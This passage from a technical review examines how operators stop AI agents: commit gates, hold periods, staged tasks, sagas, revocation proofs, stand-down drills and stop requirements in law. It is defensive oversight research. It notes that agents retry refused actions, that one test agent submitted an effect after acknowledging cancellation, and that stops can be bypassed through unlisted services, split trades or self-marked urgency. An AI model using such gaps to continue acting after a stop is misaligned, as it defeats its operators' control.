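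The information an agent receives after a refusal also affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on actions that were no longer safe. When the models were told only that the version had changed, and were then shown an out-of-date copy of the data, they tried again in 48.2% of cases. When they were told which condition had failed and shown its current value, they tried again in 1.6%. The guard would have refused those attempts anyway, but fewer attempts mean less load on the gate and fewer chances to find a gap in it.

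### Overhead and verification

The checks are fast compared with the actions they control. Khan's gate takes about 0.05 milliseconds to respond to a program on the same computer. Saving each decision to disk first, so that a crash can't erase a stop, raises this to about 7 to 11 milliseconds. In twenty customer-service conversations from τ-bench, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and blocked none of the twenty legitimate writes.

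Santos-Grueiro reports that the program that selects a justification takes, on average, 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that makes the same decision. The whole process, including the reservation and the write, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is still short compared with a model request that takes several seconds.

Downtime is likely to be a bigger problem than delay. If the gate fails, tools must refuse to act, because otherwise anyone could bypass a stop by crashing the gate. This means every covered payment waits until the gate is running again. A group of backup gates can shorten the interruption. In Khan's single test of this, a backup took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused an effect that the failed gate had already released.

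Both authors formally verified their designs, but mainly as mathematical models. Khan proved that a model of SoundGate's rules has the four intended properties for any number of runs and effects, and a model checker searched about 75 million states of a smaller version without finding a violation. To check that the working program matches the model, Khan gave both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference. Another tool checked the working code by trying every order in which two threads could use it, though only in three small scenarios. Khan describes this as evidence that the code matches the model, not as proof.

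Random testing exposed a fault in the gate. When a tool resubmitted a held effect with the approval mark switched off, the gate released the effect but left the original on its waiting list, so a later approval would have released it again. Model checking found a second fault in how the gate recorded late rejections.

Santos-Grueiro's proofs also concern a model, not the Python programs used in the experiments. They assume that every effect passes through the service, that the check and the write are one step, and that the services that issue approvals are honest. A company could therefore have some confidence in the logic of either design and still fail to stop an agent that acts through a tool the company forgot to put behind the check.

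### The purchasing agent with a check at commit

Suppose the company adds the check to the services that carry out its agent's actions. These services then refuse every request from the agent once the stop order reaches them, so the stop window falls from 45 seconds to the 5 seconds the order may take to arrive.

Each of the 20 workers can make at most three payments in that time, so together they can make at most 60, down from 180. The bank limits each payment to €5,000, so the largest possible loss after the stop order falls from €900,000 to €300,000. At the usual rate of one payment per worker per minute, the company should expect only one or two payments in that time.

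The 5-second figure is exact for the ordering site and the supplier database, because the company controls both and can build the check into them. The bank offers no such check, so the company has to add the time the last released payment order takes to arrive. If sending takes at most a second, the window for payments is about 6 seconds.

Until the stop order arrives, the services have no record of it and will pay forged invoices along with genuine ones. The company can reduce the risk during those seconds only by delivering the order faster or delaying the payments.

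## Holding, staging and compensating for effects

If the company delays its agent's payments, a stop order can arrive before they go out. The commit gate can hold a requested effect for a fixed time, the *hold period*, before releasing it. If the gate records a stop during that time, it drops the effect.

### How long to hold an effect

Call the hold period h. An effect that the agent requests at time u commits at u + h, unless the gate has recorded a stop by then. A stop order takes at most P seconds to reach the gate, so the gate records an order issued at time s no later than s + P. The stop is certain to arrive in time if

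s + P ≤ u + h,

or, rearranged, if u ≥ s + P − h. The gate therefore blocks every effect that the agent requests from s + P − h onward.

For the purchasing agent, P is 5 seconds. Without a hold, the gate is certain to block only requests the agent makes at least 5 seconds after the order to stop. With a 5-second hold, it blocks every request the agent makes after that order.

To catch the first forged invoice, the hold must also cover the time the accountant takes to react. If D seconds pass between the first bad request and the stop order, that request came at s − D, so h must be at least D + P. If the accountant presses the button after 20 seconds, the company needs a hold of 20 + 5 = 25 seconds.

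A shorter hold still blocks all bad requests except those made in the first D + P − h seconds. If the accountant takes a minute, a 25-second hold lets through the forged payments that the agent requested in the first 40 seconds.

The hold does not shorten the stop window. The gate keeps releasing payments during the 5 seconds the stop order takes to arrive, and up to 60 can still commit. But if the hold lasts 25 seconds and the accountant reacts within 20, the agent will have requested all of those payments before the first forged invoice.

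This calculation assumes that every covered effect passes through the gate and that the gate checks for a stop in the same atomic step as the release. The stop must cancel waiting effects as well as new requests. The gate must time the wait itself, starting when a request arrives, because an agent that supplied its own timestamps could backdate a payment and skip the wait.

P must be a true upper limit. If a network fault delays the stop order by 30 seconds, a 25-second hold expires before the order arrives. The company can guard against this by having the gate release effects only while it keeps receiving fresh confirmation that nobody has issued a stop, which works like a lease.

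D is the least reliable of these figures because nobody can guarantee how quickly a person will notice fraud. Twenty seconds is realistic for an automatic monitor or someone watching the payments as they appear. If the accountant reviews the list every evening, D can be almost 24 hours, and the company needs a hold of about a day.

### A race between a trade and a revocation

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) applies a hold to an agent that trades on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record to which a network of computers adds a new block of transactions at intervals. The agent's owner, Alice, has permitted it to trade up to $50,000. She can revoke the permission, but the revocation counts only when it is final, meaning the network can no longer reverse it. In the paper's example, a block takes 12 seconds and finality takes about 20 blocks, or 4 minutes.

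Every trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, before it can execute. The wallet program then checks whether the permission is still valid. In the terms above, h is 64 blocks and P is 20, so Alice has 64 − 20 = 44 blocks, or just under 9 minutes, to revoke the permission after the agent submits a trade.

| Event | Alice revokes after 1 minute | Alice revokes after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
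| The agent submits a $50,000 trade | Block 0 | Block 0 |
| Alice submits the revocation | Block 5 | Block 50 |
| The revocation becomes final | Block 25 | Block 70 |
| The trade can execute | Block 64 | Block 64 |
| Result | The wallet refuses the trade | The trade can go ahead |

Of the revocations submitted during the 64-block wait, only those submitted in the first 44 blocks will be final before the trade executes. The paper's proof wrongly extends this to all 64 blocks, but the result it is meant to prove is correct because it covers only revocations submitted before the wait begins.

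This is a worked example that Ramil and colleagues did not test on a live network. Their figure of 20 blocks comes from observed delays, but the guarantee needs the longest delay that could occur. The threshold also lets an agent avoid the wait by splitting the $50,000 into five trades of $10,000, unless the wallet adds up related trades.

### Staging a whole task

Holding each effect separately can leave a task half done. Suppose the agent orders goods at second 0 and requests the payment at second 8, and each effect has a 10-second hold. If the gate records a stop at second 12, the order has gone out but the payment has not.

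*Staging* avoids most of these cases. The system prepares all of a task's effects, holds them until the task is complete, and then releases them together. This would also have stopped SoundGate from releasing the email announcing a payment that was still waiting for approval, because both would have waited for the same decision.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that stages an agent's tasks in three phases:

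1. **Prepare.** The agent works on a private copy of its files. Cordon puts outgoing actions, such as messages and calls to other services, in an *outbox* without sending them.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the task as a whole against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's rules.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards both.

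Cordon also records which results the agent derived from which sources, since steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are both normal parts of the job, so a check can detect the danger only if it can trace the message back to the log.

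Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, which paired nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45 tasks. The existing defences prevented the effect in 14, missed it in 26, and detected it only after it had happened in the other 5. Cordon blocked the effect before it happened in all 45.

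The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues wrote the tasks around risks that become visible when a system examines the whole task. They also built their own versions of the existing defences and used only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. None of the tests involved an operator's stop order, but a stop that aborts the task would discard the outbox, as a failed check does.

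Staging did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks. The agent completed 90% of a set of customer-service tasks from τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It completed every task in a command-line set either way.

In 15 trials with failed tasks, Cordon typically undid file changes in about 4 milliseconds and left nothing behind, and the agent could always continue. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes, typically left 73 differences, and the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials.

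These results apply only to files. Cordon applies a task's file changes together, but it has to send messages and payments to separate services and can't take them back. If a stop arrives after Cordon has sent an email but before it has sent a payment, the task is still left half done.

Staging also fails when a later step needs an outside party's response to an earlier one. If the agent must quote the supplier's order number in the payment, it has to place the order before it can prepare the payment.

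### Waiting until the facts are settled

A hold ends when its time is up, even if nobody has checked the payment. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes an irreversible action wait until the agent's notes are settled. It is for agents that share a memory, where one agent may write down a wrong fact and another may pay a refund because of it.

In MemTX, a new note is tentative at first. Before accepting it, the system checks the evidence for it, whether it is still current, and whether it conflicts with other notes. While a tentative note is pending, even one by the same agent, MemTX blocks irreversible actions such as refunds and emails. The agent must settle or discard the note before trying the action again.

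If a note later proves wrong, MemTX also withdraws the conclusions that agents drew from it. It marks any reversible action based on the note for compensation and logs any irreversible one as a leak. It does not carry out the compensation itself.

The main test had 90 tasks, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 were harmless. MemTX had the highest success rate of nine methods on four of five language models, at 81% to 96%. On the fifth, GPT-5.5, it scored 76%, behind a version of Cordon with added functions at 78%.

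Li and colleagues then decided 24 refund cases using the notes that each method had accepted. With MemTX, no agent took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, but with the other methods agents did so in 12.5% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the model.

Such a gate can prevent harm even without the rest of MemTX. When Li and colleagues added only the gate to one of the other methods, that method's rate of harmful actions fell from 50% to 25% on four of the models and from 29% to 12.5% on the fifth. But the gate contributed little to MemTX's success rate. Removing it did not visibly change the success rate in the main test, and in a harder set of 56 tasks it mattered in one group of four, in which an agent acts on an outdated note. MemTX's higher success rate in the main test came mostly from checking the notes and withdrawing conclusions drawn from wrong ones.

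These experiments used a weak form of the gate. The strict form also requires at least one fully checked note before an action that affects the outside world, though even an unrelated note satisfies it. Applying the strict form to every task made no clear difference for the four stronger models when the existing notes were fully checked. When they were not, agents failed 13 to 17 more of the 56 harder tasks, mostly because they could no longer do legitimate work.

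MemTX's gate does not check for stop orders, so it can't replace a stop check. In some of the harder tasks, MemTX correctly refused an outdated note but accepted it when the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. A stop on a single transaction would fail in the same way, so a stop must apply to the whole run.

### Participants that have promised to commit

Releasing a task's effects together is harder when several systems carry them out. Suppose the company wants a purchase recorded in both its payment service and its stock database, or in neither. The classic solution is *two-phase commit*, in which a coordinator first checks whether every participant can commit and then sends them all the same decision.

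*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Lamport, 2004) describes the protocol. Each participant starts in a working state, in which it can abort by itself. When it is ready, it saves what it needs to complete its part and tells the coordinator that it is *prepared*, which is a promise to commit if the coordinator tells it to. When all the participants are prepared, the coordinator can decide to commit and tell them.

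A stop order has a different effect at each stage:

| When the stop arrives | Who can still abort |
|---|---|
| The participant is working | The participant or the coordinator |
| The participant is prepared, but the coordinator has not decided | Only the coordinator |
| The coordinator has decided to commit | Nobody |

A prepared participant can't determine whether the coordinator has already decided. Suppose the payment service has received the decision to commit and paid, but the message to the stock database is late. If a stop order made the database abort, the company would have paid for goods with no order in its records.

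Killing the database program doesn't solve this, because the promise is saved on disk. When the program restarts, it has to get the coordinator's decision and follow it. If the coordinator has crashed, the database has to wait until someone repairs the coordinator, and Gray and Lamport's basic protocol sets no limit on that wait.

The company should therefore send its stop order to the coordinator, which can abort the purchase at any time before it decides to commit. That decision is the commit point for the whole purchase. A participant may carry out that decision much later, so a database entry that appears a minute after the stop doesn't prove the stop failed.

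Gray and Lamport's protocol, Paxos Commit, makes a long wait less likely by using several coordinators. With three, the participants can reach a decision even if one coordinator fails. But a prepared participant still can't abort by itself.

Few outside services will make this kind of promise to a customer's agent. A card authorisation comes close but, unlike a prepared participant's promise, expires if no decision comes.

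### Sagas

Waiting for a joint decision is impractical when a task takes days. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database transactions, which hold resources that shorter ones need and so delay them. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a *saga*, with other work allowed in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run *compensating transactions* to amend the part it has done.

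The purchasing agent's order for 100 chairs could be a saga:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| Reserve the chairs with the supplier | Cancel the reservation |
| Pay a €300 deposit | Ask for the deposit back |
| Send the supplier a list of staff and their desks | Ask the supplier to delete the list |

If the accountant cancels the purchase after the deposit, the company undoes the steps in reverse order, asking for the deposit back and then cancelling the reservation. No system has to keep anything locked in the meantime.

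When each step commits separately, others can see it and act on it immediately. A compensating action therefore has to account for whatever others have done since the step committed, whereas a database that aborts an ordinary transaction only discards changes that nobody else has used.

### When compensation fails

Compensation can't make disclosed information secret again. The supplier may delete the list of staff, but someone may already have read or copied it. If the agent leaks a password, the company can change it to prevent further use, but it has no similar remedy for leaked employee names.

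Compensation also fails when someone else has taken what the company needs to get back. For example, if the agent mistakenly cancels the reservation for a machine and the supplier sells that machine to another customer, the company can't compensate by reserving it again. It could still buy a similar one, perhaps at a higher price or after a long wait.

The stop can prevent compensation. If the accountant cancels the run after the deposit, SoundGate blocks every later effect from that run, including the request to return the deposit. The company is left with a half-finished purchase even though the stop worked as designed.

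The company could let the agent continue with compensating actions only, but this is risky if the agent caused the problem. A refund is also a payment, and a fraudster posing as a customer may be trying to get one. It is safer to have a separate program run compensating actions from a list the company wrote in advance, after the accountant approves each one. The company must also exempt these approved actions from the ban on commits after a stop, or every repair will break the commit deadline.

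Compensation can also start too early. If the company asks the supplier for a refund as soon as a payment request times out, the supplier may truthfully reply that no payment has arrived, and the payment may go through a few seconds later. The program has to find out what happened to each step before compensating for it.

How much the company can undo depends heavily on the order of the steps. If the agent reserves the chairs first and pays last, the company can cancel almost everything until the final step. If the agent pays first, the company will have to try to recover its money when any later problem occurs.

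### The cost of waiting

Holding, staging and sagas have different costs:

| Cost | Holding each effect | Staging the whole task | Saga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The hold period | Until the task is complete and has passed its checks | No added delay |
| Stale data | The facts may change during the hold | The facts may change at any time during the task | Little risk, because each step takes effect at once |
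| Half-finished tasks after a stop | Possible | Possible only while the system is releasing the effects | Common, and the company has to compensate |
| Approvals | None needed | One per task, if a person has to approve it | Needed for compensating actions after a stop |

The delay matters most if a worker waits for each payment to finish. With a 25-second hold, a 2-second payment takes 27 seconds, so a worker can make about two payments a minute instead of 30. The purchasing agent's workers usually make only one a minute, so they could keep up. The company would have to exclude the hold from the 30-second limit on each call, or only 5 seconds would remain for the payment itself.

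The longer a payment is held, the more likely it is that the facts behind it have changed. If a price changes at random about once a minute, it has a 34% chance of changing during a 25-second hold. The gate can check the price again at release, as commit-time authorization does, but it will refuse some payments and the agent will have to start those again. Bank details change much less often, so a payment for a fixed invoice can safely wait for hours.

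If every payment needed approval, the accountant could not keep up with 20 workers that each make one payment a minute. They would make 1,200 payments an hour, which would take more than three hours to approve at 10 seconds each. Staging reduces the number of decisions by combining a task's effects, but in Chen and colleagues' test with every request approved, 45 tasks still required 45 approvals. The average task took 31 seconds, including the wait for approval, compared with 26 seconds without Cordon.

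With a hold, the accountant has to act only when something looks wrong. But the payment goes through unless someone stops it, so a hold is useless while nobody is watching. A reasonable compromise is to require approval for large payments and a hold for the rest, if the company also limits the total of small payments to one supplier.

Some effects lose their value if they have to wait. After Ramil and colleagues' 13-minute delay, the price of an asset may have moved so far that Alice no longer wants the trade. If other traders can see the pending trade, they can also buy first and drive up the price.

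For other effects, waiting causes harm. If an agent blocks a stolen company card, a 25-second hold gives the thief another 25 seconds to spend money. Such protective actions should skip the hold, even though blocking the wrong card also causes trouble. The company has to decide in advance which actions qualify. In MemTX, the system's configuration sets a task's risk level, and the agent can't change it. The same rule makes sense for holds, because otherwise an agent could get a forged invoice paid immediately by marking it as urgent.

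## Proving that a stop is complete, and what rules require

After the accountant tells the purchasing agent to stop, somebody has to confirm that the stop is complete before the company can safely ask for refunds or start a replacement agent. The agent's acknowledgement isn't enough, because it shows only that the agent received the stop order.

### What an acknowledgement leaves open

The problem is worst when the agent has *delegated* work, so that another agent or an outside service now holds it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* compares the signals that an operator might take as proof of a stop. For the purchasing agent, they could look like this:

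| Signal | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| A logistics firm's server acknowledges a cancellation | The delivery booking goes through, because the server agreed only to try to cancel it |
| The agent's process has ended | A job that it scheduled runs at midnight |
| The login service has revoked the agent's credential | A second credential, which the agent created with the first, still works |
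| The mail server reports an empty queue | A message already on its way to the queue arrives a moment later |

Switching off everything the agent has ever used may also stop work that should continue. Suppose the logistics firm runs one booking worker for both the purchasing agent and the company's returns agent. If the accountant has the worker disabled, customers' returns stop too, but if it keeps running, it may finish the purchasing agent's bookings.

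### Quiescence for one source of authority

*Quiescence* is the state in which nothing the stopped agent started can still commit an effect. The paper defines it relative to a *root*, the original permission that gives an agent and all its delegated work their authority. The purchasing agent and the returns agent have separate roots, so the returns agent can keep working after the accountant retires the purchasing root. Quiescence then requires that no further covered effect can rely on the retired root, and that the records account for every effect that got through during the stop.

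The protocol tracks everything that can keep a permission alive, including tasks, credentials, queued messages, timers, reservations and retries. It works in five steps:

1. A central ledger retires the purchasing root, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it. In the same step, the ledger freezes a list of the services it has to check and the messages still in transit.
2. Each service that can commit an effect puts up a *fence*. After that, it refuses any request that relies on the retired root.
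3. Each service lists the work it still holds under that root. It must end or block each item, prove that the item committed before the fence, or move it to another valid root.
4. The services account for every message in transit.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and gives a verdict.

The ledger can't put up every fence at the moment it retires the root, so the logistics firm might accept a booking between steps 1 and 2. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt showing that the booking came before the fence.

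The stop window therefore ends when the last fence goes up, although proof may come much later. If three services put up their fences 2, 4 and 6 seconds after the stop order and the last report arrives after 90 seconds, the stop window is at most 6 seconds, but the accountant has to wait 90 seconds for confirmation.

For messages in transit, the protocol compares three lists: messages sent under the root, those on the ledger's frozen list, and those with a final outcome (accepted, refused or expired). Each message has its own number, and the same numbers must appear on all three lists. Comparing totals would be unsafe because they would still match if one message got lost and another arrived twice.

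To handle shared workers, the protocol records which sets of roots can authorise each piece of work. If either the purchasing root or the returns root is enough on its own, the work can continue after the accountant retires the purchasing root, but the system must first reauthorise the same remaining task under the returns root in one atomic step. If the work needs both roots, it must end. Without this rule, the booking worker could finish the purchasing agent's orders just because the returns agent is also allowed to use that worker.

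The verifier returns one of three verdicts. It returns *quiescent* only if every listed service has reported, every fence is up, every item has an acceptable outcome and the message lists match. It returns *not quiescent* if it finds something still live, such as an open task. It returns *indeterminate* if evidence is missing or contradictory. A service that never answers stays indeterminate, however long the accountant waits.

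### What the protocol assumes

The paper proves that a verdict of "quiescent" is never wrong, provided nine assumptions hold. For example, the list of services must be complete, each service must enforce its fence and report accurately, and records must survive crashes. The complete list is probably the hardest assumption to meet, just as complete mediation is for a commit gate. If the company leaves a service off the list, the verifier could declare the agent quiescent while that service is still making payments.

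To prove that the verifier eventually reaches this verdict, the paper also assumes that the amount of work is finite and that every service eventually answers. Neither assumption sets a time limit, so the protocol can prove that a stop is complete but can't guarantee that this will happen within d seconds.

The paper also proves that if a service can neither list its pending work nor put up a fence, no verifier can always reach the right verdict from the remaining evidence. The bank in the purchasing example can do neither, so a verdict could cover only what the company's own commit gate releases, not what the bank does afterwards.

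The tests consisted of 17 scripted cases with no outside services. In five of them, a worker had an effect ready when the cancellation arrived, acknowledged the cancellation, and then submitted the effect anyway. The effect went through in the two cases that relied on cancellation alone and in the one case that retired the root without a fence. The system refused it in the two cases that retired the root and used a fence. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately altered records. This is good evidence that the system follows its own rules, but nobody has shown that a real bank or logistics firm could supply the reports it needs.

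### A revocation that missed four gateways

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested how misleading an acknowledgement can be. The test system had eight checkpoints, called gateways, between agents and their tools. Each gateway kept a local copy of the agent's permission. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways.

The researchers blocked the network path between the second receiver and its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged the notice and saved it to disk, but its four gateways never got it. They let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of the 112 wrote a file or a database row. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in all 30 rounds on a second set of machines. With the path open, none of the 225 calls got through.

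About half of the calls got through because half of the gateways were cut off, so this share doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice.

The acknowledgement can also make the fault harder to repair. Keycloak, the open-source login server in the experiment, treated the notice as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, so it no longer kept the notice for a receiver that asked for missed events.

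Liu and colleagues divide the evidence for a completed revocation into six stages:

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The notice is in the outgoing queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has saved it |
| C4 | Every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent |
| C5 | Separate records of the effects show that none committed during the observation period |

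The revocation is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold. C0 to C3 are not enough, because two runs can have identical records up to C3 even if every gateway gets the notice in the first run and one gateway in the second misses it and lets a payment through. A rule that uses only those records must classify both runs the same way, so it will either wrongly count the second run as complete or fail to count the first.

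The monitoring program gives one of four verdicts: complete within the stated limits, partly enforced, indeterminate, or violated. A late confirmation from a gateway can't change a violation into a success.

The researchers compared three rules for judging whether a stop is complete, using eight scripted cases, only one of which was complete. The rule that accepted C3 as proof called all eight complete, so it was wrong in seven. The rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five, and the full rule was wrong in none. The researchers had written the cases to test their own program and made the comparison afterwards, so it illustrates how the rules differ but is not an independent test.

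They also ran a live agent, based on GPT-4.1-mini, that could choose its next action after each refusal. When the revocation worked, the agent made 31 more calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation was saved but not enforced, it made 344 more calls and caused 145 effects. The agent passed only 4 of its 60 task runs, so a more competent agent may behave differently.

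A verdict of "complete" covers only registered gateways, expected calls and a finite observation period. It can't rule out effects through an unregistered gateway. With a one-hour observation period, it also can't rule out an email scheduled for next week.

### A stand-down drill

Neither study measures how many seconds a stop window lasts. A company can measure its own with a *stand-down drill*, in which it stops a working agent and records what still takes effect. The purchasing company could set up test suppliers whose bank accounts and mailboxes it controls, so that payments and emails follow their usual routes without reaching outsiders.

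The drill needs a heavy load. All 20 workers should be in the middle of slow payments, with more calls waiting. The agent should also have delegated some work:

- a delivery booking with the logistics firm
- a retry due in two minutes
- an email in the mail server's ten-minute hold
- a bank transfer dated three days ahead

Each effect should carry a unique label so that the company can trace it.

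The stop time runs from when the accountant presses the button to the last covered commit. In some drills, the accountant should press the button just after the dispatcher has read the stop flag, because that is the worst moment. The company should take the time of the last commit from the test suppliers' bank records and mailboxes, not from the agent's own log. If the clocks that record the press and the commit can each be wrong by up to ε seconds, the company should add 2ε to the result.

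One drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The accountant presses the button |
| 10:00:02 | The agent acknowledges the order |
| 10:00:41 | The last worker's payment commits |
| 10:07:30 | The mail server releases the held email |

The measured stop window is 450 seconds. A company would have recorded only 41 seconds if it had stopped watching after a minute, and 2 seconds if it had relied on the acknowledgement. In this drill, the company has to keep watching for three days, until the future-dated transfer is due.

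A quiet period after the stop may mean only that the agent had nothing left to do. In three of the 20 runs where the revocation worked, Liu and colleagues' agent stopped on its own before making another call, and they recorded these runs as "no exposure", not as successes. The company should therefore keep sending labelled test requests with the stopped agent's credentials and check that every service refuses them. It should also restart the machines and repeat the requests, in case a restart removes a fence.

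At least one drill should include a fault, such as a blocked path between the stop button and one service. If the completion report still lists the stop as complete, the company knows that the report depends on acknowledgements.

A drill can disprove the calculated bound but can't prove it. If a stop takes longer than the bound, the calculation has left something out.

### Three questions to ask of a rule

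A drill can test a legal or technical requirement only if the requirement specifies a time, the event that starts the clock, and what must have ceased when the time is up. Few do:

| Requirement | Time | Event that starts the clock | What must have ceased |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None | Not specified; the system must reach "a safe state" |
| EU trading rules, kill function | "Immediately" | None | Unexecuted orders |
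| EU trading rules, alerts | 5 seconds | The event that calls for an alert | Nothing |
| IEC 60204-1, machine stops | None | The stop command | The machine's movement |
| ISO 13855, stopping distance | Measured for each machine | A sensor detects a person | The dangerous movement |
| Proposed US AI Kill Switch Act | None for the stop itself | The government's order | Whatever the order covers |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state and gives no public authority the power to press the button. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. An agent that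 only pays invoices probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading are more precise about what must stop. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, which are its in-flight actions, on every trading venue it is connected to. Completed trades stand. The regulation requires alerts about a problem within five seconds but sets no fixed time for stopping it.

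IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The standard leaves the stopping time to the designer, who sets it by assessing the risks.

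ISO 13855, revised in 2024, uses stopping time to calculate how far a safety sensor must be from the danger. The basic formula for this distance is S = K × T, plus allowances for factors such as how far a hand can reach past the sensor. K is the person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection to the end of the dangerous movement. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the machine stops 0.3 seconds after detection, the sensor must be at least 0.6 metres away, plus the allowances.

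This is the best model for a rule on agents. A regulator could require each company to measure its stop window and set its spending limits and hold periods to match, since no single deadline would suit both a trading agent and one that books meeting rooms. A company could lawfully have a slower stop if it gave the agent less power or delayed the effects of its actions for longer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a clear starting event but no deadline. The sponsor's text of July 2026 would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident, such as one that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would then have to preserve the model and its records,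 notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable".

The bill would require officials to check compliance, for example through an audit or a site inspection, rather than treat the company's confirmation as proof. It does not specify whether work that an agent has already handed to other services must also stop. A company that violates an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and without a deadline, the company and officials could disagree about when the violation began.

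Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In early October, Perez listed it among proposals that had not become law.

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. None of the forty provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, which may be necessary when the agent has delegated work.

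Some of the surveyed rules do include times. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, but the provider's other customers can continue. Microsoft's internal standard from 2022 comes closer to a limit on response time, because it requires developers to document how long it takes to turn a feature off at every endpoint.

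A government can also order a stop without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to act. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July.

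### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The study used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop classification rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part.

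For each of the remaining 1,213, the coding recorded what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible:

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was possible, but the technology did not exist | 126 | 10% |

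Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%). Somebody could have stopped it in 340 of those, which leaves 632 incidents (52% of the total) without a usable stop. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers brought about most of the 241 stops that did occur. A technical cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32.

In 506 of the 632 incidents without a usable stop (80%), the missing element was authority, and Perez concludes that for most harms the problem is mainly legal. This result depends heavily on a coding rule that counted harms from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the grounds that the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. According to the instrument, reliable screening of such content is also not technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably have classed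 many of these cases as technical.

The classification is also uncertain because the two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of incidents. No figure exists for how often they agreed on "legal" or "technical". When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, five needed correction. The database also contains mostly reported harms, so it will miss many successful stops.

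For agents, the result is reversed. Of the 35 incidents in which an agentic system had no usable stop, people lacked the technology to stop it in 30 and the authority in only 5. However, 15 of those 30 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. The purchasing company has the authority to stop its own agent, so its difficulties are technical too, but six cases are too few to show whether this is typical of software agents.
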